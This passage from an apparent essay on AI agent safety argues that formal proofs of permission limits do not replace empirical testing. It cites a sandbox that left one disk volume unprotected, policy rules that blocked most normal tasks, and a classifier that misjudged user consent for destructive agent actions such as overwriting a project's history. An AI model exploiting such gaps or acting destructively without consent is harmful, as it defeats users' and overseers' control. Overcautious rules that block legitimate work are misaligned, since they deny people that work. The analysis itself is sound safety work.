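A critic could say that operators shouldn't rely on any of these premises. An agent without a tool for sending money can't send it, whatever an attacker writes and whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. Attackers look for an input that the evaluator missed, so a guarantee that covers every input is worth more than any number of passed tests. Some policies, such as the gate in *Governed Individuation*, already offer such guarantees.

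This is a good argument for fixed limits on the worst actions, but it doesn't remove the need for tests. A proof covers only the actions and tools in its mathematical model, so a proof about the disk volume that Jing's sandbox protected would not have revealed the gap on the other volume. A proof also doesn't show how many normal tasks the rules will block. ActGov's rules passed their formal check and still blocked most normal tasks on an unfamiliar benchmark.

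Users also tend to loosen strict permissions. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of those rules in effect allowed any code to run, so proving that the software enforces them correctly would be almost useless. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

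Consent is even harder to put into a fixed rule. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A rule can require consent, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the user gave it, and only tests can show how often that judgement is wrong.

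Proofs are most useful against rare attacks that could cause a catastrophe, where staged release helps least. If a proof shows that the code makes a catastrophic action impossible, the operator doesn't need to wait for such attacks to measure how often the policy stops it.
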